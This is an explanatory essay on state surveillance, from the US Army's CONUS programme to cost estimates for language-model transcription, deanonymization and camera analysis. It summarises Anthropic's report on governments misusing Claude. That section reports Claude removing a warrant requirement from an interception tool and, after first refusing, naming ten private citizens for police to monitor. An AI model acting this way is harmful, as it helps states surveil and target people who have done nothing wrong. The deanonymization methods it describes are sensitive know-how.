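During the Vietnam War, the U.S. Army ran a domestic intelligence programme called CONUS (continental United States) Intel. It had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. The programme began in 1965 as preparation for riots. It grew until agents were sending thousands of reports a month to a database outside Washington, covering clergymen and politicians as well as protesters, according to The American Scholar's *Spies Among Us*. Time's *Nobody Asked* reports that the files included Adlai Stevenson III, later a senator, because he had attended a peaceful political rally.

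Christopher Pyle, the captain who exposed the programme, taught at the Army's intelligence school in Maryland and was not one of the programme's field agents. One of his classes was on this subject. He told American RadioWorks that he learned of the domestic spying in March 1968, shortly before he was due to leave the Army. On a tour he saw a stack of computer punch cards about ordinary citizens, most of whom had done nothing more subversive than go to a college talk or a church meeting, according to Common Dreams (2020). He told a fellow instructor that he would write an article once he was out.

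He left in July 1968, but the article took another year and a half to appear. The New York Times turned it down. The Washington Monthly published it in January 1970, and 41 newspapers reprinted it.

Other insiders also came forward. In December 1970 Senator Sam Ervin read a letter from a former agent, John O'Brien, on the Senate floor. O'Brien and two other former agents testified before Ervin's Senate Judiciary subcommittee the following February, and their statements are in the Congressional Record. The subcommittee concluded in its report that the monitoring had been of no practical use to military commanders and had mostly covered peaceful people. In 1971 the Defense Department barred the military from collecting information on most civilians who had no connection with it.

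The reform was real but incomplete. Destroying Army files did not erase the information the Army had already shared with the FBI, the CIA and local police. Protesters who sued lost 5–4 in the Supreme Court in 1972 because they could not point to any specific harm. Baskir's *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* describes hearings in 1974 on a bill to ban such surveillance, but Congress never passed the bill. Democracy Now! (2009) reported that a military operative had spied on peace groups in Washington State.

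### Whom reluctance protects

Sotomayor's argument in *Jones* assumed that limited resources and public hostility restrain abusive policing. This assumption holds only if the people who carry out surveillance are reluctant to do wrong, and often they are not.

Most of the Stasi's informants were apparently willing. In an internal survey published by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, informants mostly gave conviction or duty as their reason for cooperating, and only a minority mentioned pressure. But they were answering the Stasi, so they had reason to sound loyal. Many people refused to inform without serious consequences, though the Stasi could then ask someone else. Often it was enough to tell a few friends about the approach, because an informant whose friends knew was useless.

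Operators may also be eager to watch people they know. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley of 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse of its surveillance systems since 2003. One serviceman, on his first day with access, searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend. A woman targeted a foreign phone number she had found in her husband's mobile. Twelve cases in ten years is few for such a large agency, but several were discovered only because the people responsible confessed, so there may have been many more.

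Personal misuse seems to be more common with police databases. The Associated Press reported in 2016 that database misuse had led to more than 325 firings, suspensions and resignations of American police officers over three years. Officers had looked up romantic partners, neighbours and journalists. The true number is presumably higher, since no central body keeps count.

The British camera operators showed a more common problem, which was choosing people by type because they had far too many to choose from and little else to go on. Norris and Armstrong found that 93 percent of the people they singled out were male and 39 percent were teenagers. Black people attracted attention 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would suggest. The operators had no visible reason for watching 68 percent of the black people they followed, compared with 35 percent of the white people.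 In one case, two operators followed a young black man who had exchanged a handshake and a piece of paper with a friend. They suspected a drug deal and trained a camera on the shop he entered, expecting him to run out with stolen goods, but he worked there.

The reasons for watching, recorded for hundreds of people, are much stronger evidence of bias than the arrests are of its absence. Teenagers made up 18 percent of those arrested and black people 9 percent, which does not support the idea that the operators were simply following the people most likely to offend. But these percentages are consistent with a total of only 11 people, one of them black, so they are weak evidence either way. In the inner-city borough, a police officer had told the operators to give priority to black youths, so the bias was not always a matter of individual prejudice.

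Women got little protection from the cameras. In nearly 600 hours, operators watched one woman for her own safety, as she walked to and from a cash machine, and about five women for voyeuristic reasons. One night, operators and police officers watched a couple argue in the street for 25 minutes, cheering and booing. The man hit the woman hard enough to make her stumble, and nobody went to help. In the same study, police did go out and make arrests for less serious assaults between men outside nightclubs.

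Reluctance limited how much action the cameras led to, but some people benefited more than others. The authorities spared drivers to keep them happy, while operators followed teenagers in hooded jackets from camera to camera.

### Restraint and delay

A refusal restrains an institution only if the institution cannot get someone else to do the same work. Qwest's refusal gave its customers some protection, although their calls to people on other networks could still appear in another company's records. From May 2006 the secret court ordered phone companies to hand over such records, so a company could no longer simply decline.

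Senior officials are harder to replace, but even their refusal may only delay surveillance. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to certify that the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme was lawful, and he and other officials prepared to resign. President Bush gave way on part of it, and the agency stopped collecting internet metadata (records of who contacted whom) in bulk. Four months later it started again under an order from the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The refusal had forced the government to find a legal basis and bring in a judge.

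Disclosure is different because one person can be enough. Suppose that *n* people work on a secret programme and each has the same small chance *p* of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The Army's programme ran for about four years before Pyle's article. With 1,500 agents, that is about 6,000 years of work for one exposure, so *p*, the chance that any one agent exposes the programme in a given year, is very roughly 1 in 6,000. At that rate, a programme with 1,500 people has a 22 percent chance of exposure in any one year and a 92 percent chance over ten years. With 20 people, the chance over ten years is 3 percent. If agents refused to work at the same rate instead of exposing the programme, the larger programme would lose one agent every four years, with little effect on its work.

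A rate based on a single case could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The formula also treats each person's decision as independent, but O'Brien came forward only after Pyle had. Still, whatever the exact rate, a secret programme that needs fewer people has fewer who might expose it.

Exposure then has to reach somebody who can act on it. Pyle had a magazine willing to print his article and a senator willing to hold hearings. An East German could get out of informing by telling friends about the Stasi's approach, but had no free press or independent parliament to turn to.

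The institution may also find another way to get what it wants. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under court orders that began in 2006. Congress restricted the programme and later ended it. According to Just Security, government agencies have since bought location records, browsing histories and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, on a far larger scale than the programme Snowden exposed.

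## What can automated analysis do, and what does it cost?

Software can now do most of the desk work of surveillance, such as transcribing and translating calls, linking and searching records, and writing reports. When the material is already text, this costs a tiny fraction of a person's wage. Processing audio and video costs more, and the cheapest models make many mistakes.

### The jobs that software can take over

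Speech recognition does the work of the monitor who listens to a wiretap and the transcriber who types it up. It turns a recording into text and timestamps each passage so that someone can check the original. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, lists live transcription at $0.017 a minute, or about a dollar an hour. An older OpenAI list priced transcription at $0.003 to $0.006 a minute.

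Machine translation can do part of a linguist's work, and OpenAI charges $0.034 a minute to translate live speech. At that rate, translating the FBI's 1.2 million hours of unheard audio would cost about $2.4 million, a small fraction of the bureau's 2004 translation budget. That estimate is too low, because the linguists did more than translate and the FBI could hardly send secret recordings to an ordinary commercial service. But even at ten times the price, the work would have fitted within the budget.

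Software can do the clerical work of matching records to one person. A police file, a phone bill and a visa application may list the same woman under three spellings of her name and two addresses. The software compares the records field by field and adds up a score, giving more weight to a match on a rare value than on a common one. A shared mobile number, which probably means the records belong to one person, adds more to the score than the surname Smith, which many people share.

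Search by meaning replaces the researcher who knows what is in the files. A model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An analyst can type "people arranging to demonstrate" and find a message about bringing banners to the square on Saturday, even if the message contains none of those words.

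A prison officer who reads letters and decides which ones matter is sorting them. To build a classifier for this task, programmers used to need hundreds or thousands of letters that people had already labelled, and each new criterion required new labels. A language model can sort by a criterion written in ordinary English, such as "mentions a plan to bribe a member of staff", and changing the criterion takes a minute.

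A language model can also write the analyst's report, reducing a month of calls to a page with references to the recordings. The summary may leave out the one sentence that mattered, and anyone who reads only the summary will not notice the omission.

AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, can do a detective's desk research. Given a name, an agent might look up the person's car registration, search old complaints for the address on it, and then search call records for a phone number it found in a complaint. It chooses each query based on the last result. A detective with access to the same databases could do this too, but only for a few names a day.

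### What language models add to older software

Keyword filters are cheap but return a lot of irrelevant material. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) used a hand-checked list of 253 political terms to collect every social media post that contained at least one of them, 168,591 in all. A language model then labeled the posts, with people deciding the cases it left unclear, and 102,310 (61 percent) turned out to be unrelated to politics. AI agents wrote the posts, so the share might differ for human writing. The figure also leaves out any political posts that used none of the 253 terms.

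Record-linking platforms, such as those Palantir sells to police forces and intelligence agencies, are far more capable, but they used to need data in fixed fields such as name, number plate and date. They could show that two suspects had phoned the same number, but not what either had said. Suppliers now build language models into these platforms, so analysts can also ask open-ended questions about unstructured text.

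In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match people's profiles on LinkedIn, where most users give their real names, to their accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. An older method, which compared people on 332 fixed attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, ranked the right account first for only 5.1 percent of them. A system built from language models, which worked from whatever people had written, did far better.

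### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

The researchers could check a match only if they already knew who owned the account, so they found 987 LinkedIn profiles that Hacker News users had linked to from their own accounts. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from those Hacker News accounts and mixed them with others to make a pool of about 89,000.

A language model first summarised what each account revealed about its owner's life. The system then used embeddings to find the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile. A cheap model picked the most likely match from these, or none, and a more capable model checked the pair and rated its confidence in the match. If the confidence was too low, the system made no guess.

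Precision is the share of the system's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of findable people whom it correctly finds. With the threshold set for 99 percent precision, recall was 45.1 percent for the full system, 4.4 percent for embeddings alone, and 0.1 percent for the older method, so most of the gain came from having models compare the candidates.

Increasing the number of candidates protected people only a little more. At 90 percent precision, recall fell from 68.3 percent with 1,000 candidates to 55.2 percent with 89,000, and the researchers roughly project 45 percent for a million. How much a person had written made a larger difference. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match users across the sets using only their opinions of films. At 90 percent precision, they matched 3.1 percent of users who had discussed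 one film in both sets and 48.1 percent of those who had discussed ten or more in both.

The researchers also gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 Hacker News users, without direct identifiers, and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 (67 percent), misidentified 25, and made no guess for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The researchers think the same work could take a human investigator hours.

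These users had chosen to link their accounts to their real names, so they had probably been less careful than people with something to hide. A more realistic test used interviews with 125 scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists who had talked about their past research. As far as the researchers could judge, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly.

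Real searches also include many accounts that belong to nobody on the investigator's list. Suppose a share *π* of accounts have a match on the list. For those accounts, the system guesses correctly at rate *R*, which is its recall, and wrongly at rate *M*. For accounts without a match it makes a guess, necessarily a wrong one, at rate *F*. Then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + *πM* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

As matches become rarer, precision depends more on *F*. In a test on Reddit accounts, the researchers reported a recall of at least 9 percent at 90 percent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That requires *F* to be no higher than about one in a million, but they tried only 5,000 accounts without a match, far too few to measure such a low rate. Even if the system made no wrong guesses on those 5,000, *F* could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000, which would put precision below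 2 percent. The results for a known list of likely candidates are much better supported than the claim about very rare matches.

### Guessing someone's politics

Language models can also infer things that people have not stated. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 3,511 Debate.org members who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had been popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

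The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), and averaged it over the two parties. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.62 on Reddit when it judged a user's comments in one forum at a time. When the researchers combined its judgements on each user and counted only those it was most confident about, its score on non-political forums reached 0.80, or roughly one user in five wrong. The same method scored 0.69 on Debate.org.

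When GPT-4o inferred the political allegiance of Debate.org users, it scored 0.74 from their arguments about religion, almost the same as the 0.75 it scored from their arguments about politics. Arguments about sport, music and films revealed less. Someone under surveillance who avoids discussing politics may therefore still reveal their political allegiance.

The models did not outperform people. Five human annotators read samples of the Reddit users' comments to check the labels and were right 85 percent of the time on average, although they may have seen more political material than the models did. The test was also easier than classifying a real population, because every user belonged to one of two camps of about equal size. In a real population, many people support neither party or take no interest in politics.

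Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download, scored 0.62 on single Debate.org arguments but only 0.53 on Reddit comments, barely better than chance. Reddit comments are short and casual, like many of the messages an agency might want to read, so the cheapest model may be nearly useless for some kinds of text even if it is good enough for others.

### Watching 100 million cameras

Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated what it would cost to have a model look at the pictures from every surveillance camera in the United States. Patel, who hosts a podcast about technology, published the essay in March 2026. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds from each, 1,000 tokens a frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. The arithmetic for one camera over a year is:

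- 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 = 3,153,600 frames
- 3,153,600 × 1,000 = about 3.15 billion tokens
- 3,154 million tokens × $0.10 per million = $315

For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion a year, well over twice the FBI's budget. But surveillance could start in a single city, and one with 1,000 cameras would pay $315,000 a year, less than the cost of three FBI agents.

Patel gives no source for the number of cameras or the price. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the number at about 70 million in 2018, so 100 million in 2026 is plausible. The price was among the lowest on the market. Google Cloud's price list for late 2026 gives $0.25 per million image tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, and half that for work that can wait. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still cost $0.10 in October, according to *Gemini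 API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a guide by the software vendor Morph.

The number of tokens per frame also varies. Google Cloud counts 258 tokens for an image in its live service but 1,120 in some of its image models. The table changes one of Patel's assumptions at a time.

| Assumption changed | One camera, per year | All cameras, per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $315 | $31.5 billion |
| 70 million cameras | $315 | $22.1 billion |
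| 258 tokens a frame | $81 | $8.1 billion |
| $0.25 per million tokens (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) | $788 | $78.8 billion |
| $2.00 per million tokens (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | $6,307 | $631 billion |
| One frame a second | $3,154 | $315 billion |
| A 50-token note on every frame, at $0.40 per million | $378 | $37.8 billion |

Taking one frame every ten seconds misses many brief events. A car at 30 miles an hour crosses a 30-metre view in just over two seconds, so it has about a one in five chance of appearing in a frame. Two people who exchange a package in three seconds have a 30 percent chance of being captured during the exchange, and even then a still picture may not show what they are doing. Taking a frame every second would capture nearly all such events but cost ten times as much.

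An agency can avoid much of that expense. Simple motion-detection software can discard frames of an empty car park before they reach a language model. The agency can also run a cheap model on most frames and a better one on the few that look interesting, much as Lermen and colleagues used a stronger model only to check the final match.

Storing a year of frames from one camera would add only about $76 a year. This assumes that each frame takes up 100 kilobytes, for a total of 315 gigabytes, and that storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month. Connecting the cameras would be harder. They belong to millions of shops, landlords and households, many of whom keep the footage on a recorder in a back room. Patel's estimate doesn't include the cost of obtaining it from them.

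Even with all these additions, the model is far cheaper than a person. Paying people $50 an hour to watch one camera around the clock would cost $438,000 a year, although they would see what happened between the frames the model analyzes.

### Reading a year of one person's speech

Analyzing text costs even less. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day says 5.84 million a year. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 7.8 million tokens, which a model priced at $0.10 per million tokens could process for 78 cents. A human listener would need about 650 hours to hear the same words at 150 a minute, which would cost $32,500 at $50 an hour.

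The figure of 16,000 words comes from a study published in 2007 by the psychologist Matthias Mehl, whose volunteers wore a recorder that switched on at random intervals. *Are we talking less?* (Rajalakshmi, 2026) reports Mehl's newer estimate of about 12,700 words a day, from some 2,200 people in studies between 2005 and 2019. The lower figure would reduce the annual cost to 62 cents and the listening time to about 515 hours.

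People differ far more than the two averages do. Blue (2025) reports in *Do women talk more than men?* that the quietest volunteer spoke about 100 words a day and the most talkative more than 120,000. Between the ages of 25 and 64, men averaged 18,570 words a day and women 21,845. These differences don't change the conclusion, because reading even the most talkative volunteer's words would cost only about $6 a year.

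Transcribing 650 hours of speech costs about $117 at the lowest rate on OpenAI's older price list, 150 times as much as having a model read the transcript. At the live transcription rate in OpenAI's November list, it costs $663. Some models can process audio directly, which is cheaper. Google Cloud counts 25 tokens for each second of audio in its live service and charges $0.50 per million audio tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If the same count applies to that model, 650 hours would cost $29.

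These figures assume that somebody has already cut out the silence. A hidden microphone would also pick up traffic, television and other people. If it recorded for 16 hours a day and the model processed everything, the cost would rise to about $263 a year, which is probably less than the cost of installing the microphone.

Transcribing a year of speech from 340 million people would cost $40 billion at the lower OpenAI rate, and reading the transcripts would cost about $265 million more. No government has recordings of everything its people say, but an agency that already has text, such as emails or chat messages, can pay only for the reading.

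### How fast the price is falling

Patel expects the cost of his camera system to fall quickly, because he assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, the cost would fall from $30 billion to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. It warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later put the factor at five to ten a year. Patel's tenfold figure is near the bottom of the first range and at the top of the second.

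List prices for the cheapest models have moved more slowly. Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 2025 at $0.10 per million tokens, and Morph found the same price in October 2026. The newer Flash-Lite models cost $0.25 and $0.30 at Google Cloud. OpenAI's cheapest current model, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.05 on a discounted service that the company is closing down. At Patel's rate of decline, his $0.10 would have fallen to about $0.02 between March and November.

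His assumption could still hold, since it concerns the price of a fixed level of ability and the newer models are presumably better. But suppliers seem to be offering customers who buy cheap models more ability for their money rather than much lower prices. An agency that only needs a model to note who walks past a camera may have little use for the extra ability, so its bill would fall more slowly than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

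Patel's conclusion does not depend on a tenfold fall, though. The price would have to fall by a factor of 3.2 a year to go from $31.5 billion in 2026 to $300 million in 2030. If it only halved each year, the system would still cost about $2 billion in 2030, which a large government could afford.

The cost of a task may also fall more slowly than the price of a token, because many newer models generate long reasoning before they answer. Google Cloud charges for this reasoning at the output rate, which for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is $2.50 per million tokens, compared with $0.30 for input. Reading the transcript of an hour-long call (12,000 tokens) and writing a 300-token summary would cost about 0.4 cents. If the model also produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the cost would rise to about 1.7 cents.

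Extra reasoning is sometimes worth paying for. When Lermen and colleagues told the model to reason longer in the film test, recall at 99 percent precision doubled from 1.4 to 2.8 percent. An agency that wants fewer mistakes may put part of the money it saves on tokens toward longer reasoning.

### Locked data and uncertain answers

Automated analysis makes messages cheaper to read, but it does not help when an agency cannot open them. Encryption already prevents the police from reading messages on many wiretaps. They can sometimes get around it by putting spyware on a phone or persuading someone in the conversation to hand over the messages, but they have to do this one target at a time. Automated analysis also cannot help with most in-person conversations, because they are not recorded.

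An agency also cannot tell from a model's output alone which of its conclusions are true. In the political study, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o did little better than chance when its stated confidence was lowest and scored above 0.8 when it was highest. They could establish this only because they had a party label for every user. An agency looking for people planning an attack has very few confirmed cases to test a model against, and it may never learn about the plotters the model missed.

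Lermen and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Anthropic interviews. They rejected two of the agent's answers because details in the interview contradicted the person's academic profile, but they had no independent record to confirm the rest.

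## Has automation already replaced surveillance staff?

Software now does surveillance work that used to require engineers, translators and analysts, but hardly any published figures show that an agency employs fewer people as a result. Most of the public evidence on language models comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on customers the company banned for misusing its model, Claude. The surveillance cases date from January to July 2026 and involve people linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali, as well as a commercial surveillance vendor.

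### Engineers

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build an interception system, Lakana 360, for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises people by their voices when they change SIM cards, and infers who may have met in secret. An officer can enter any phone number and have a language model write a dossier on the person who uses it. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from this feature.

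Claude did the job of a software engineer and, according to Anthropic, did not analyse the intercepted material. A model on the intelligence service's own computers produces the dossiers, so the system kept working after the consultant's account was banned.

A small intelligence service that wants such a system would normally buy one from a foreign vendor, because it has too few programmers of its own. Claude therefore probably took work from a vendor's engineers, or made possible a system that Mali would otherwise have gone without. This does not mean that Mali dismissed any engineers. Anthropic does not estimate how many engineers the job would have taken or how many officers now use the system.

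Engineering is largely a one-off cost, which small agencies cannot spread over thousands of cases as large ones can. Cheap engineering therefore probably helps poor and small agencies most.

In Iran, a provincial security unit in Qom also relied on Claude for its engineering. The unit built a Firefox add-on, disguised as a prayer-times tool, that collected people's identities from social networks. It also built software that matched phone numbers to names. A second unit, which shared no code or staff with the first, had Claude build a web interface for Arman, the case-management system where both units kept their files. A file in Arman lists a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action".

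### Translators

A Chinese operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to spy on Uyghurs in Syria. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. The operator used separate tools to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into Chinese-language records of individuals, noting who was short of money or still had relatives in Xinjiang. The operator then spent several days trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units. Claude wrote the recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in.

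The operation ran without a translator, whereas the FBI had struggled for years to hire enough linguists to get through its foreign-language recordings. The operator spoke no Arabic and could not tell whether a message sounded natural, so they had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check the messages. However, a model that gets a dialect wrong when writing may well miss the same mistake when checking. Anthropic does not say whether anyone in Syria agreed to inform, and it is unclear how well the operation worked.

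### Analysts and clerks

In its overview of the surveillance cases, Anthropic writes that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Axios repeated the claim in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*.

Anthropic's detailed account of the case does not support the claim that automation has replaced surveillance staff. It describes one operator, running what was probably a religious-affairs desk, who had Claude turn sources in several languages into files on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong. Claude did the work of a translator, an analyst and a clerk, including filling in the official template, which had headings for scandals and for leverage over the target. But Anthropic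 gives no staff numbers from before or after the change, and does not explain how it learned of the earlier teams.

The monthly output is also hard to interpret. If the office produces 2,000 investigations a month, the least that "thousands" could mean, one person working 176 hours would have just over five minutes for each, too little to check the files with any care. Ten people would have 53 minutes for each investigation, but the office would then still have a fair number of staff.

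The second Iranian unit used Claude as an analyst. It ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets (presumably the "hundreds of thousands" of posts in the company's overview) and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. At ten seconds a tweet, one person would need 431 hours to read them all, or about three months of full-time work. At 40 tokens a tweet, a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens could read them for 62 cents. Even at fifty times that price, it would cost $31.

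That comparison may overstate the language model's contribution. Network analysis depends largely on who replies to whom, which ordinary software can count, and Anthropic does not say how many of the tweets Claude itself read or whether the unit already knew of the 39 accounts. The unit certainly still had staff, with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in one year, or roughly 25 every working day.

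A municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate tasks close to clerical work: collecting material from websites, querying a government surveillance database and sending supervisors a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. In a related case, a local state security bureau automated its daily briefings on overseas dissidents, then wrote a manual so that the rest of the bureau could do the same, presumably expecting to still have staff who would use it.

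The third user in this group, a police academy student, wanted a weekly report on threats to stability. Claude refused at first but later named ten private citizens for the police to intercept, question or monitor. Choosing people for follow-up is an investigator's job and has more serious consequences than formatting a report.

Sometimes automation saved little labor. Another Chinese operation, probably run by a contractor for government clients, used Claude to score news articles for political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. The automated system, which had its own operating manual, handled between 15 and a little over 30 articles a day, roughly the work of one clerk. If each article were 800 words, one person could read 30 of them in about an hour and a half and spend the rest of the day writing the briefing.

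### What one company can see

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it found and that they are not typical misuse. These cases therefore cannot show how common this kind of automation is. A police unit that tried Claude for a week and went back to its old methods would not be among them. On the other hand, the company sees only its own customers, so it would miss a security service that relied entirely on other models. All the surveillance cases involved Claude models less capable than the company's best. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, because reporting that one person did a team's work with Claude makes the product look capable, even when that work is spying.

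Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Axios, more modestly, that governments are automating "parts of the job" and that AI is making their surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom they target. In nearly every case, the targets belonged to groups that these governments have long watched. But cheaper analysis can let them monitor more people within each group. The religious-affairs operator had files on private citizens as well as cardinals, and one of the people under surveillance taught at a college affiliated with Falun Gong. A small team of human analysts might never have got to such low-priority targets.

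### Facial recognition and police hiring in China

The available figures on staff concern an earlier kind of automation, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied its use in China. They searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms. They compared these contracts, by prefecture, with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. A prefecture is an administrative area with about four million people on average.

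A year after a local police force bought the technology, its hiring was significantly lower and desk officers made up a larger share of its recruits. This is the most direct evidence that automation has reduced the demand for surveillance staff. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software can take over work from patrol officers, but that the police still need desk staff to analyse its output.

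The reduction cannot have been very large in absolute terms. The average prefecture hired 59 officers a year, so even stopping hiring entirely would have left a typical force only 59 people smaller after a year. Slower hiring also does not mean that anyone lost a job, and a force that has just bought software may hire fewer people simply because it has less money left.

The technology does seem to have suppressed unrest, but this was difficult to measure because the police bought more of it in places that had just had unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), purchases in the following quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A simple comparison might therefore make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. The researchers got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest on a given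 day. In one version of their model, the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest is

effect = 0.918 − 0.227*A*

where *A* is the amount of facial recognition the local police have already bought, in standard deviations above the average. With average purchases (*A* = 0) the effect is 0.918. With purchases one standard deviation higher it is 0.691, or about a quarter less.

The estimate is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the model the reduction is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. High-resolution cameras alone did not reduce unrest, but combined with facial recognition they cut the weather's effect on unrest by about half. Collecting more pictures apparently made little difference until the police could analyse them.

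### Larger police budgets and more arrests

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, found that police spending in China rose with the adoption of the Golden Shield Project, which connects police databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. This suggests that automation did not simply replace staff. The software has taken over detection, but police still have to act on its alerts. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to the station to stop the journey.

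About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase of the project by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared the counties in the two groups with a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in early counties) − (change in late counties)

The change in the late counties serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the system. This estimate is valid only if spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as it roughly had before 2005. By this method, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 11.6 percent more in the early counties. A second method, which accounts for each county's spending in the previous year, puts the difference at 3.6 percent. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The new equipment does not explain the increase, because the central government paid for most of it and the local budgets leave it out.

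The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. Using a database of known political prisoners, Xu found that each pilot county detained about 0.095 more people a year than it otherwise would have. He describes this as almost a doubling, since the average for all counties was 0.13. That is only about 63 extra prisoners a year across all the pilot counties, but the database surely misses many cases.

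Xu's explanation is that a dictatorship has to keep everyone reasonably content, for instance with welfare, if it cannot tell its determined opponents from the mildly discontented, but that once it can identify the determined ones, arresting them is cheaper. Welfare spending did grow more slowly in the counties that finished the first phase early. The shortfall in welfare and similar spending was about 60 percent larger than the increase in security spending, so the money had not simply moved to the police budget.

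Police hiring can fall while security spending rises. A force may recruit fewer officers but pay skilled ones more, or spend the savings on detaining people. The two studies also cover different technologies, and Xu's spending figures end in 2007, before the facial-recognition contracts begin. Neither study involves language models. Still, Xu's results give reason to doubt that a state will use automation to cut its security budget. They also complicate Klein's remark about targets, because the Chinese police presumably arrested more of the same kind of people they had always wanted to arrest.

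### British intelligence agencies

Much less is known about intelligence agencies in democracies, which rarely describe their methods. Privacy International, a campaign group, concludes in its November 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* that British agencies are "likely" using AI to summarise and translate documents, profile people and find important information in large collections of data. The group acknowledges that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions about what the tools can do and how other countries use them.

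Part of this is documented. The group's companion article, also called *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, recounts that in 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said publicly that their agencies used AI for tasks such as summarising and picking out key information. The claims about profiling and choosing targets are largely inference. They are sensible, since an agency that collects more than it can read has good reason to use such tools, but they provide no information about staff. The article also mentions £330 million that the British government has allocated over four years to a fund for technologies with both civilian and security uses. Some of that money may go to AI, but outsiders cannot say how much of it will pay for surveillance.

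The journalist James Ball makes a stronger claim in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026). He imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI personas to join protesters' chat groups, then matching the members to their purchases and faces before a march begins. He writes that all the technology for this exists and is already in widespread use. That may be true of each part, but he presents the whole operation as hypothetical.

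Police use is better documented. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform. It finds some of the same weaknesses in democracies as in autocracies, including staff who do not properly carry out the human checks meant to prevent errors and abuse. It examines how governments design and run these systems, and does not measure how many jobs the systems replaced.

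### Immigration monitoring in the United States

American immigration agencies often hire contractors to monitor social media, so some of their staffing plans are public. In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked companies for software that could predict which foreign visitors were likely to be dangerous. The Washington Post reported in 2018 that ICE had dropped the idea and planned instead to have about 180 people monitor 10,000 visitors it considered high-risk, or about one monitor for every 56 visitors. The contract was expected to cost more than $100 million.

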